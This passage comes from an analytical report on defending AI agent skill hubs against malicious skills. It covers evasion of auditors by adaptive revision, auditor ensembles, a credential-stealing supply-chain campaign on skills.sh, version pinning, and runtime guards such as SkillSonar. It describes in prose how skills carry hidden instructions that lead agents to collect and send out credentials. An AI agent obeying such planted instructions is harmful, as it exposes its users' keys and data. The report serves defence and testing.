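A limit also has to apply to a person, or at least to something that is hard to replace. A limit of three submissions per account does little if an author can open another account in a minute. ClawHub has required publishers to have a GitHub account at least a week old, which delays a new identity but adds little other obstacle. OpenClaw's *Skill format* also requires skills imported through the website to come from a public repository that belongs to the signed-in GitHub account and is not a copy of someone else's project. Authors who publish from their own computers don't face this restriction.

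OpenClaw also checks daily for signs of publishers abusing ClawHub. Strong enough signs can trigger an automatic warning, and if they persist past a deadline, ClawHub may act against the account automatically. It can also hide a publisher's future skills until someone reviews them. These rules make it harder to publish hundreds of malicious skills from one account, as the most prolific ClawHavoc account did. They would do less against an author who publishes one carefully tested skill from an account with a clean history. OpenClaw has not published figures on how many malicious authors the rules stop or how many honest ones they delay.

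Legitimate developers often publish several corrections in a day, so a low limit on all submissions would hinder them. A hub could instead count only blocked versions and send the skill to a human reviewer after the third one. The reviewer could compare the versions, which an auditor cannot do if it receives one package at a time.

### Private and varied checks

A hub can make an attacker's private tests less reliable by keeping part of the audit secret. For example, it might use an open-source auditor with an undisclosed model or add unpublished rules. A dynamic auditor can also vary the tasks it sets and the fake files it supplies.

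Hiding which model an auditor uses could help, since AI-Infra-Guard's recall depends heavily on the model. But an attacker who knew the likely candidates could test a skill against all of them.

Random variation can even help a malicious author if the hub allows resubmission. Suppose a hub has three models and a malicious skill passes only the first. If the hub picks a model at random for each submission, an author who keeps resubmitting the same files has an 80% chance of success within four attempts. If the hub picks once for each skill and keeps its choice, the chance stays at 33%, at least until the author opens another account. Requiring skills to pass all three models would block this one, but at three times the cost and with more false alarms.

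Carlini and colleagues say a secret should be easy to replace and that queries shouldn't be able to reveal it. An undisclosed model meets the first condition but may not meet the second, because each verdict gives some information about the model. Keeping the model undisclosed also means honest authors can't fully check a skill before they submit it. No study of skill auditors appears to have tested a private check against an author who knew it existed and could submit skills to learn about it.

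### Accepting only what the auditor can read

A skill's author can hide harmful content in a file that the auditor skips. A hub can prevent this by refusing such files, which is simpler than building an auditor that can analyse every format.

ClawHub used to accept only text-based files, including scripts and common data formats, under an earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Skill format*. The security company Trail of Bits praised this rule in *The sorry state of skill distribution* because it ruled out compiled programs and archives without seriously limiting what a skill could do. OpenClaw has since dropped the rule. ClawHub now accepts all regular files whatever their extension, passes the complete package to its scanners, and includes text files up to a certain size in its text analysis. The scanners may still be unable to interpret compiled files, so the change gives skill authors more places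 to hide something.

Trail of Bits proposed a similar restriction for Cisco's skill-scanner, as an optional strict mode. It checks a package against the Agent Skills specification and disallows files the tool cannot scan. The proposal also extended the tool's full set of rules and code analysis from Python and Bash to JavaScript and TypeScript. Trail of Bits calls the improvements quite limited, since many other languages still lack rules, and a skill that misleads the auditor's model through ordinary text can meet the specification.

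Package size matters as well as file type. ClawHub limits each package to 50 megabytes, as it did under its old rule. At about four bytes per token, 50 megabytes of plain text is roughly 12 million tokens, while skill-scanner used about 8,200 tokens per audit in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Even a text-only package can therefore be far too long for the auditor to read in full. A hub that wants complete audits needs to either limit packages to a size its auditor can read in full or never count an incomplete audit as a pass.

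Restrictions like these cause problems for skills that need images, fonts or document templates. A hub could allow a few such formats after converting each file to a standard form, or have a person review the exceptions. Even then, the restriction would only ensure that the auditor reads the upload step in the CSV skill, and the auditor could still fail to identify that step as theft.

### Using several auditors

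An author who has learned to get past one auditor may fail against another. The gain is easiest to calculate if the auditors' errors are independent. With Qwen3.6, skill-scanner missed 4.9% of malicious skills in the tests by Yang and colleagues, and AI-Infra-Guard missed 12.5%. Both would then miss only 0.049 × 0.125, or about 0.6%. The false alarms combine too:

| Rule for blocking | Recall | False-positive rate |
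|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner alone | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard alone | 87.5% | 13.6% |
| Either auditor blocks, if errors are independent | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| Both auditors block, if errors are independent | 83.2% | 2.4% |

Blocking a skill when either auditor flags it would make repeated attempts much less useful. Over 20 independent attempts, an author would have about a 12% chance of success, compared with 63% against skill-scanner alone. But the hub would also block 29% of benign skills. At the other extreme, if AI-Infra-Guard missed every malicious skill that skill-scanner missed, adding it would not improve recall.

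In Zhou's results, a second auditor added little protection. Of 57 skills that had passed AI-Infra-Guard and caused verified harm, 50 also passed SkillVetter without further changes. Only about four would have passed if SkillVetter had missed them at the rate Yang and colleagues measured for skill-vetter on ordinary test skills. That comparison is rough because SkillVetter and skill-vetter may not be the same tool. The published interval of 77% to 94% for the pass rate is also too narrow, because the 57 skills came from no more than 16 successful starting skills.

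Zhou tested carry-over in only one direction. AI-Infra-Guard might catch many skills revised to pass SkillVetter, which would benefit a hub that uses both. Ji and colleagues found much less carry-over than Zhou did, as skills rewritten to pass skill-scanner barely affected a simple agent-based auditor. Similar auditors probably share more weaknesses than different ones, so a static auditor and a dynamic one would be a better pair to test than two that both use a language model to judge the package.

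Different auditors can still share a simple limit. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills on ClawHub that neither VirusTotal nor ClawScan had blocked, and one of them exceeded the size limits of both.

How a hub combines auditors' results also matters. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub uses one review that considers static signals, findings from SkillSpector and AI-Infra-Guard, VirusTotal results and context supplied by the publisher, so a finding from one auditor does not automatically block a skill. This should avoid many false alarms, but it also lets a single reviewer dismiss a correct finding, and the publisher's context gives a malicious author one more input to revise.

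An author with private copies of all the auditors can revise a skill until every auditor passes it. No published study appears to have measured a combination of auditors for adaptive leakage, the chance that a revised skill both passes and does verified harm.

### Keeping the same verdict when the wording changes

Another approach is to make the auditor less sensitive to changes that leave the harm intact. *Structured Security Auditing and Robustness Enhancement for Untrusted Agent Skills* (Lv, Tang et al., April 2026) presents SkillGuard-Robust, a static auditor designed to give an original malicious skill and its rewritten versions the same label. It labels skills benign, suspicious or malicious, and a suspicious skill goes to a human reviewer instead of loading automatically.

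The audit has four stages. The first gathers evidence from every file and weights it by the file's role, such as main instructions, script or reference document. For each kind of risk, the combined score is

s = 1 − (1 − α₁e₁)(1 − α₂e₂) … (1 − αₙeₙ)

where eᵢ is the strength of the evidence in file i, from 0 to 1, and αᵢ is the weight for that file's role. If SKILL.md contributes 0.5 and a script contributes 0.4, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Taking only the stronger file would give 0.5. The formula therefore makes it harder for an author to lower a score by spreading the evidence over several files.

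In the second stage, a language model checks selected passages, but only for skills with uncertain scores. It looks for hidden instructions that override the intended behaviour, data transfers under a harmless description, and setup steps that fetch something from outside. It reads at most six files, each up to a limit of 700 to 2,800 characters, which saves money but leaves long files partly unread.

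The third stage combines the model's answers with the original scores and resolves conflicts between patterns. It labels a skill malicious if there is strong evidence of a hidden override. It does the same for strong evidence of a disguised transfer, unless the model's explanation suggests that the skill is mainly fetching something for its setup. In that case, it labels the skill suspicious.

The fourth stage compares an original skill with its rewritten versions. The auditor changes the original's label from suspicious to malicious if at least two rewrites are available and it labels all of them malicious with sufficient confidence.

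Lv and colleagues used 581 packages, made up of 253 clean skills, 95 risky originals and 233 rewrites. On a collection of 404 of these that leaves out the main development set, they compared the stages with Qwen2.5-14B, a general-purpose model that read the whole package and gave one verdict:

| Auditor | Correct choice between benign and not benign | Malicious originals labelled malicious | Original and rewrite given the same label |
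|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.0% | 55.7% | 90.0% |
| SkillGuard, first two stages | 98.0% | 91.7% | 94.6% |
| With the third stage | 99.0% | 95.7% | 96.7% |
| With all four stages | 99.5% | 98.3% | 98.9% |

The largest gain, in the middle column, matters less to a hub than it seems, because Qwen had called many of the malicious skills suspicious and a hub would have held those too. The first column is closer to what a hub needs, and it implies that wrong decisions still fell from about 28 to 2 out of 404.

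Reading the whole package improved detection. On the 147 packages in the main development set, a baseline that uses structured evidence correctly labelled 66.7% of the malicious originals when it read every file, but none when it read only SKILL.md.

The fourth stage is hard to use on a hub, where nobody tells the auditor which packages are rewrites of one another. A hub could compare successive versions from one account, but it would need the opposite rule, carrying suspicion forward from the original to the rewrites, because a malicious author's later versions usually look more harmless than the first. Accuracy on the rewrites rose from 90.3% to 95.3% when the researchers added the fourth stage, but that stage changes only the labels of originals, so something else probably changed as well.

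All the rewrites existed before the test, so the test was not adaptive. Lv and colleagues leave it to future work to test rewrites by an attacker who knows the auditor. They also acknowledge that two early batches of test skills influenced the design, that many of the risky skills are reconstructions, and that the auditor did worse on a stricter test with skills from outside sources. The results are good evidence that the auditor tolerates changes of wording and layout like those in its test set, but they don't show how well it works when a skill's author sees its verdict and revises the skill.

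### Attacking the auditor before release

A developer can find out how easily attackers can adapt to an auditor by having someone attack it before skill authors do. This principle comes from research on adversarial examples, which are deliberately altered inputs. Carlini and colleagues wrote their testing advice for that research.

The developer of a skill auditor would first freeze the version, model and thresholds for release, and decide how much leakage would be too much. Testers would then receive the source code and a set of malicious skills that the developer had not used to build the auditor. They would revise these skills to evade the auditor within a stated budget, while a sandbox checked that each version still caused the intended harm. The developer would measure false alarms with the same settings, on benign skills from the hub that will use the auditor.

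If the testers succeed too often, the developer changes the auditor and repeats the test with new starting skills. Reusing the old ones could reward a narrow fix that recognises only the attacks already found. New testers would also help, since the first group may keep using methods that worked before.

Lan and Xiao's experiment shows why good initial results are no substitute for this. They chose two static auditors for their revision test because both had done relatively well on the original skills. After the attacker revised the skills, neither auditor caught any of them.

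Separate results for each kind of attack are more useful to a developer than one average because they show where the auditor needs more work. *Defense-as-Skill* reran its attacks against the finished guard and found that they succeeded less often than without it in all six categories. The success rate was still 26.7% for attacks on the limits of what an agent may do, compared with 8.3% for attacks on privacy and data flow.

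Cost is a weak reason to skip the test, because the automated part is cheap enough to repeat whenever the developer changes the auditor's model or rules. Zhou spent between $5.58 and $14.50 on each configuration of 20 starting skills, so 100 starting skills would cost roughly $28 to $73 per configuration at the same rate. Skilled human testers would cost far more.

Publishing successful attacks could help malicious authors, but a developer can publish the method and the rates without publishing the attacks. Zhou plans to release the testing framework and the rules for verifying harm, and to disclose the working malicious skills only to the affected companies. Other teams could then repeat the measurement on their own auditors without receiving malicious skills that already pass.

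## Protection after a skill has passed its audit

An audit covers one version of a skill, but the agent acts on whatever version is installed, along with anything that version fetches while it runs. A skill that correctly passed its audit can therefore still steal passwords a week later. Users can reduce this risk by controlling which version they install and by limiting what the agent can do after loading the skill.

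### Skills that turned malicious after people installed them

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign on skills.sh in the summer of 2026. Zenity Labs belongs to Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents and so benefits from attention to such attacks. But Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, both acted on the report.

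On 2 July the attacker copied the public repository of an AI tool called Paperclip, including its genuine skills, and published the copy under a nearly identical name. By 5 July skills.sh showed installs for the copied skills, whose files were still unchanged. On 11 July the attacker added harmful instructions that led agents to collect login keys, cloud passwords and other credentials. Zenity Labs noticed the skills late on 1 August, and the two companies removed them within 12 hours of hearing about them. The malicious versions had been available for about three weeks.

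The attacker also uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI, the public index of Python software. Outside researchers reported the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. The comparison is a little unfair to skills.sh, because the packages contained the password-stealing program, while the skills contained only instructions that led to it.

By the time of the removal, skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family of skills. This total is not the number of victims, because Vercel counts installs rather than people and the total adds up several skills that often came as a set. Individual skills showed close to 300,000 installs each, so if most people took the whole set, the total represents about 300,000 installations of it. Repeat installs would make the number of people lower still.

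Some of the installs, probably a minority, also came before the skills turned malicious. On 11 July the hub's 24-hour trending list showed 46,600 installs across six of the skills. Even if every day from 5 July had matched that figure, the total by then would have been about 326,000. An installed skill does no damage unless the agent reaches and follows the harmful instructions. Zenity Labs advises people to treat a machine as compromised if the malicious code ran on it, and to investigate other installs as possible exposures. It does not know how many people lost credentials.

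Zenity Labs doesn't report what the three auditors on skills.sh concluded about these skills, so the case isn't evidence that they missed the harmful version. An auditor would have been right to pass the skill files on 5 July. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that the researchers found hundreds of empty package names that someone had apparently reserved for later attacks. Auditors can't tell from an empty package what it will later contain.

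### Pinning a version

Version pinning keeps a skill at one version until the user decides to change it. It is the most direct protection against a change like the one on 11 July, but users generally have to request it. ClawHub's installer fetches the latest version, according to OpenClaw's *CLI*, the manual for the hub's command-line program. For skills on GitHub, the default is the latest tagged release or, if there is none, the current state of the repository, according to GitHub's *gh skill install*.

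According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, each publication on ClawHub creates a version record that cannot be changed. A user can pin an installed skill, which stops the program from updating or overwriting it until the user removes the pin. Because installation takes the latest version, someone who reads one version on the website and installs the skill later may get a newer one.

GitHub's program lets users install a specific version of a skill by naming a tag or a commit. A tag is a label such as "v1.2", and the repository's owner can normally move it to different files. A commit identifier depends on the content, so it always refers to the same files. GitHub (2026) offers publishers immutable releases, which even administrators can't alter, but the publisher has to turn them on. A user who doubts the publisher is therefore safer pinning to a commit.

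Both systems detect changes with content hashes. A hash function turns files of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character changes the fingerprint. ClawHub packs each skill with consistent compression and timestamps, so that identical files give an identical package, then hashes the package. GitHub's program records a hash of the skill's source folder at installation. According to GitHub's *gh skill update*, the program compares that hash with the online folder's hash when the user checks for updates.

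If a hub published the hash of the version it had audited, an installer could confirm that the user was getting that version. A matching hash would not show that the audit was right, and the check would miss changes to any files the hash didn't cover. In the copied Paperclip repository, malicious code appeared outside the skill files on 6 July, five days before the attacker changed the skills. A hash of a skill's own folder would not have changed until 11 July.

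Pinning would have protected people who installed the skills before that date and kept that version. Someone who first installed them on 12 July and pinned them would have kept the malicious version. Pinning also delays fixes, so a user with many pinned skills will gradually accumulate known vulnerabilities. And it doesn't cover anything a skill downloads while it runs, since that content can change without changing the package or its hash.

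### Auditing the same skill again

When OpenClaw introduced VirusTotal scanning, it said ClawHub would re-scan every active skill daily to detect any that had become malicious. Since a published version on ClawHub can't change, a second scan can only give a different result if the auditor has improved, has new malware data, checks something outside the package, or gives inconsistent verdicts. The first two are useful because a skill that seemed harmless may match a campaign that researchers identify later. OpenClaw doesn't say whether the daily scan repeats the language model's review. For new submissions, ClawHub reuses an existing verdict if VirusTotal has already reviewed a package with the same hash.

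A hub that lists skills from outside repositories has more to gain from daily audits, because the files there can change without anyone submitting a new version. But daily audits still leave up to a day in which people can install a changed skill. At the rate on the 11 July trending list, it could be installed tens of thousands of times in that period. Holding each changed version until its audit finishes would close this gap, but would delay honest authors by a few minutes. ClawHub originally published skills before scanning them, and its audit pages include a "Pending" status for unfinished audits.

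Repeated audits are expensive if they use a large model. Auditing ClawHub's 85,130 skills once using AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 would cost about $47,000, so daily audits would cost about $17 million a year. With Qwen3.6, daily audits would cost roughly $150,000 a year. A hub could save most of this by re-auditing only packages whose hash has changed, but it would then miss changes in content outside the package.

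Repeated audits also make inconsistent verdicts a bigger problem. If each audit independently had a 1% chance of wrongly blocking a benign skill, the skill would have a 97% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once in a year of daily audits. The hub could wait for two block verdicts in a row before acting, which would sharply reduce false alarms but leave a malicious skill available for another day.

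### Withdrawing a skill

Once someone has recognised a skill as malicious, a hub can stop further installs. ClawHub may quarantine or revoke the listing, and OpenClaw tells users not to install such a release unless its owner resolves the problem or a moderator restores it. OpenClaw's rules cover listings and accounts but don't mention copies already installed.

Those copies can remain for a long time. After Vercel and Microsoft removed the Paperclip skills, TechRadar reported that users still had to delete their copies by hand. Zenity Labs warns that the instructions may also survive in other repositories and on sites that collect skills. ClawHub's program keeps a record of installed skills, so it could compare them with a list of withdrawn versions and warn the user, but OpenClaw's manual doesn't describe such a check.

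A scanner on the user's machine can cover some of this gap. VirusTotal (2026) describes VT-sentinel, an add-on for OpenClaw that watches the folders an agent uses and can quarantine files already known to be malicious. By default, it looks up SKILL.md and other instruction files only by hash, so that private instructions stay on the machine. However, a hash lookup can recognise only exact copies of known files.

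If malicious code may have run, Zenity Labs also advises replacing every credential it could have reached. For a developer with dozens of keys, that can take far longer than removing the skill.

### Limits on the running agent

Pinning, repeated audits and withdrawal protect users only if someone can tell a good version from a bad one. Restricting what the agent can do while it runs can reduce the damage from a bad version even when nobody has noticed anything wrong.

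With an isolated file system, the agent runs in a container or virtual machine that holds only the files it needs for the task. The isolation software enforces the boundary, so the protection does not depend on the agent's judgement. Anthropic's Messages API provides a container, but on a personal computer the user may have to set up the isolation and then copy files in and out.

Giving an agent minimal credentials limits what an attacker can do with any that are stolen. A coding agent could have a temporary key for one project instead of a key to all of its user's projects. Better still, a separate program can hold the key and make approved requests for the agent, so the agent never has the key. Somebody has to create and renew these credentials, and tasks will fail when the permissions are too narrow.

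A list of approved network destinations limits where data can go. The agent's connections pass through a proxy, a program that forwards requests to approved addresses and refuses the rest. The network also has to block direct connections, because a malicious script can ignore the proxy setting. ClawHub's command-line program can use a proxy, so users can still install skills under this restriction. The list works best when it is short. If it includes a large website where anyone can open an account, an attacker may be able to collect stolen data there.

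The last limit is to require the user's confirmation before the agent does something consequential, such as deleting files or sending data out. *Defense-as-Skill* tested a Claude Code permission setting that asked for confirmation before file edits and tool calls. With the model GLM-5, the attack success rate fell from 48.2% to 12.2% on one test set and from 60.6% to 7.3% on the other. But the agent's average score for completing the user's task also fell, from 0.81 to 0.65 on the first set and from 0.84 to 0.72 on the second. With GPT-5.4, the score on the second set fell much further, from 0.77 to 0.26.

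The researchers also let a few common commands run without confirmation. Task scores recovered almost completely, but attacks succeeded about as often as they had without confirmation (46.0% and 61.0%). The exempted commands included running Python, and a Python program can do nearly anything on the machine, so the exemption removed most of the protection. The tests used a fixed reply to confirmation requests, so they don't measure how often a busy person would approve a harmful request.

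If a host agent automatically accepts the list of pre-approved tools in a skill's SKILL.md header, a malicious author can also decide which confirmations the user sees.

Tighter limits make an agent less useful. The Decoder calls a tightly controlled environment the only real countermeasure but points out that OpenClaw is designed for the opposite, since people install it to act on their own files and accounts. A user could run unfamiliar skills in an isolated environment and keep the unrestricted agent for a few trusted ones, but would have to remember which skills to run where.

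### A formatter that tries to send a private key

Suppose a document formatter passed its audit, and one of its scripts now looks for the user's private login key and tries to send it to an outside address. The script may have arrived in an update, or the audit may have missed it. Each control works at a different point:

| Control | Effect on the theft | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning to the audited version | The script never arrives, if an update introduced it | A script that was already in the audited version |
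| Repeated audits and withdrawal | The hub stops new installs once it detects the script | Installed copies and keys already stolen |
| Isolated file system | The script finds no key | The document, which has to be there |
| Minimal credentials | The script finds only a temporary key for one project | That project, until the key expires |
| Approved network destinations | The connection to the outside address fails | Data sent through an approved address |
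| Confirmation by the user | The user can refuse to send the key | A request that mentions only the formatting script |

Asking the user for confirmation gives limited protection here, because a user who asked for formatting will probably agree to run the formatting script. The agent would need to tell the user that the script was about to open the key or contact an outside address, which it can't do if it hasn't examined the script. The file and network restrictions still apply after the user approves the script.

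The network restriction suits a formatter particularly well because formatting needs no outside service. The approved list can be limited to the agent's connection to its model. If the script tried to steal the document instead of the key, the network restriction would still help, but the isolated file system and minimal credentials would not. The CSV skill openly uses a charting service, so the user would have to approve that service's address, and the restriction could not control which columns the skill sent there.

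None of the runtime limits would reliably stop a formatting skill that quietly changed numbers in the document. The skill needs permission to write to the file, and a user who approves the edit may not compare every number. Keeping a copy of the original would at least allow the damage to be undone.

### SkillSonar, a guard that is itself a skill

SkillSonar, a runtime guard from September 2026, takes the purpose of each action into account. *Defense-as-Skill* presents it as a skill that the agent loads alongside the others and consults before acting. The agent compares the proposed action with the user's request and assigns it one of four risk levels. It carries out routine actions and narrows the scope of slightly risky ones. If the risk is material, it justifies the action or asks for confirmation. It blocks actions clearly outside the task and tries to finish the work in a safer way.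 For the formatter, opening the document is routine, while sending a private key to a stranger is clearly outside the task.

The guard came from an automated search in which a model repeatedly edited the guard's instructions in response to successful attacks. The search kept the version with the best overall score, which was based mainly on preventing attacks, with smaller adjustments for completed tasks, interruptions and token use. With GLM-5 in Claude Code, the finished guard lowered attack success from 48.2% to 10.4% on the kinds of attack used in the search, and from 60.6% to 11.5% on two other kinds. Task scores fell less than with the confirmation setting on the kinds used in the search, and by the same amount on the other two.

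They then repeated the attack procedure against the finished guard. The table gives the success rate without and with the guard for both the fixed and the adaptive test. Attackers in the adaptive test had three rounds of revision in both cases:

| Kind of attack | Fixed: without guard | Fixed: with guard | Adaptive: without guard | Adaptive: with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data flow | 67.7% | 6.2% | 43.3% | 8.3% |
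| Execution safety | 48.6% | 5.7% | 33.3% | 10.0% |
| Operational side effects | 36.7% | 18.3% | 31.1% | 13.3% |
| Capability control | 59.4% | 14.5% | 55.0% | 26.7% |
| Resource and reliability | 61.3% | 11.3% | 45.0% | 26.7% |
| Specification integrity | 41.2% | 5.9% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

Overall, the guard cut the success rate of adaptive attacks by about half, from 45.1% to 22.9%. On the fixed tests, it had prevented about four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The two tests used different sets of attacks, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but the guard seems to be less effective when attackers can revise their attacks.

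The last row, specification integrity, covers skills that misrepresent what they do, including skills with hidden instructions. The guard did almost as well on these as on any other kind in the fixed test, but it barely helped against attackers who revised their attacks. The adaptive rates are consistent with 32 successful attacks in 60 attempts without the guard and 26 in 60 with it, a difference small enough to be chance. For privacy and data flow, the same calculation gives 26 without the guard and 5 with it, a difference very unlikely to be chance.

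The difference may come from the evidence the agent uses to decide whether an action fits the task. That evidence includes the loaded skill's instructions as well as the user's request, so a skill that misrepresents itself makes the evidence unreliable. Sending a password to an unknown address is harder to present as part of an ordinary task.

SkillSonar also depends on the agent's cooperation. In the tests, every task included an added instruction telling the agent to consult the guard first. Without this instruction, attack success was 40.0% on the familiar kinds of attack and 58.2% on the unfamiliar ones, not far below the rates with no guard. Even with the instruction, the agent may skip the guard or misapply it, and a malicious skill may try to override it. On SkillSafetyBench, the benchmark on which skill-vetter had done badly, 52.9% of attacks still succeeded with the guard, compared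 with 93.3% without it. The guard is therefore better suited to working inside an isolated environment than to replacing one. Isolation could protect the private key even if the agent ignored the guard, while the guard might catch misuse of files the agent must be able to open.

### Curated collections or open hubs

Trail of Bits argues that no amount of scanning can reliably detect malicious skills, and advises against using public hubs for any agent in a sensitive setting. It recommends that organisations keep their own collections of approved skills, pin the versions, and control who can add or update them. Anthropic supports organisation-managed plugins for some of its products. Trail of Bits maintains a curated collection itself, so it has some stake in the recommendation, although the collection is open source.

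OpenClaw agrees that scanning is "not a silver bullet", but it treats scanning as one layer among several and keeps ClawHub open to new publishers. The two disagree about whether a public hub is acceptable given these known limits, and the answer depends partly on whether users add the other layers. A hub can recommend pinning and isolation, but users who install the first skill they find are probably the least likely to do either.

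Curation takes time. If a company approves 100 skills, each skill has one update a month, and a reviewer needs half an hour per update, the reviews take 50 hours a month, not counting reviews of new skills. Employees also have to wait for new features and security fixes. Some will install unapproved skills instead, especially if the collection is small or the reviewers are slow.

Curators make mistakes too, and the disputed benchmark labels show that even careful human reviewers disagree. If an attacker takes over a curator's account, everyone who relies on the collection is exposed at once. The main advantage of curation is that an unknown author can't put a skill in front of users just by getting it past an automated auditor. A reviewer who knows a skill's history can also ask why a formatter suddenly needs network access.

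An open hub avoids the queue and gives unknown authors an audience. Outsiders can also examine everything on it, which is how Zenity Labs found the Paperclip skills while testing a large batch. But users bear the losses when a malicious skill gets through, and honest authors have to deal with false alarms. Reviewing the 85,130 ClawHub skills by hand, at half an hour each, would take one person about 21 working years, and updates would arrive faster than that person could read them.

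A hub could stay open and assign its reviewers where a mistake would affect the most people. For example, it could hold every update to a skill on its trending list until a reviewer had compared it with the previous version. The Paperclip skills were eighth on the skills.sh list on the day they turned malicious, so this rule might have caught or at least delayed the change. Developers of popular skills would have to wait for a review before each release, and an attacker could respond by making the change before the skill became popular.
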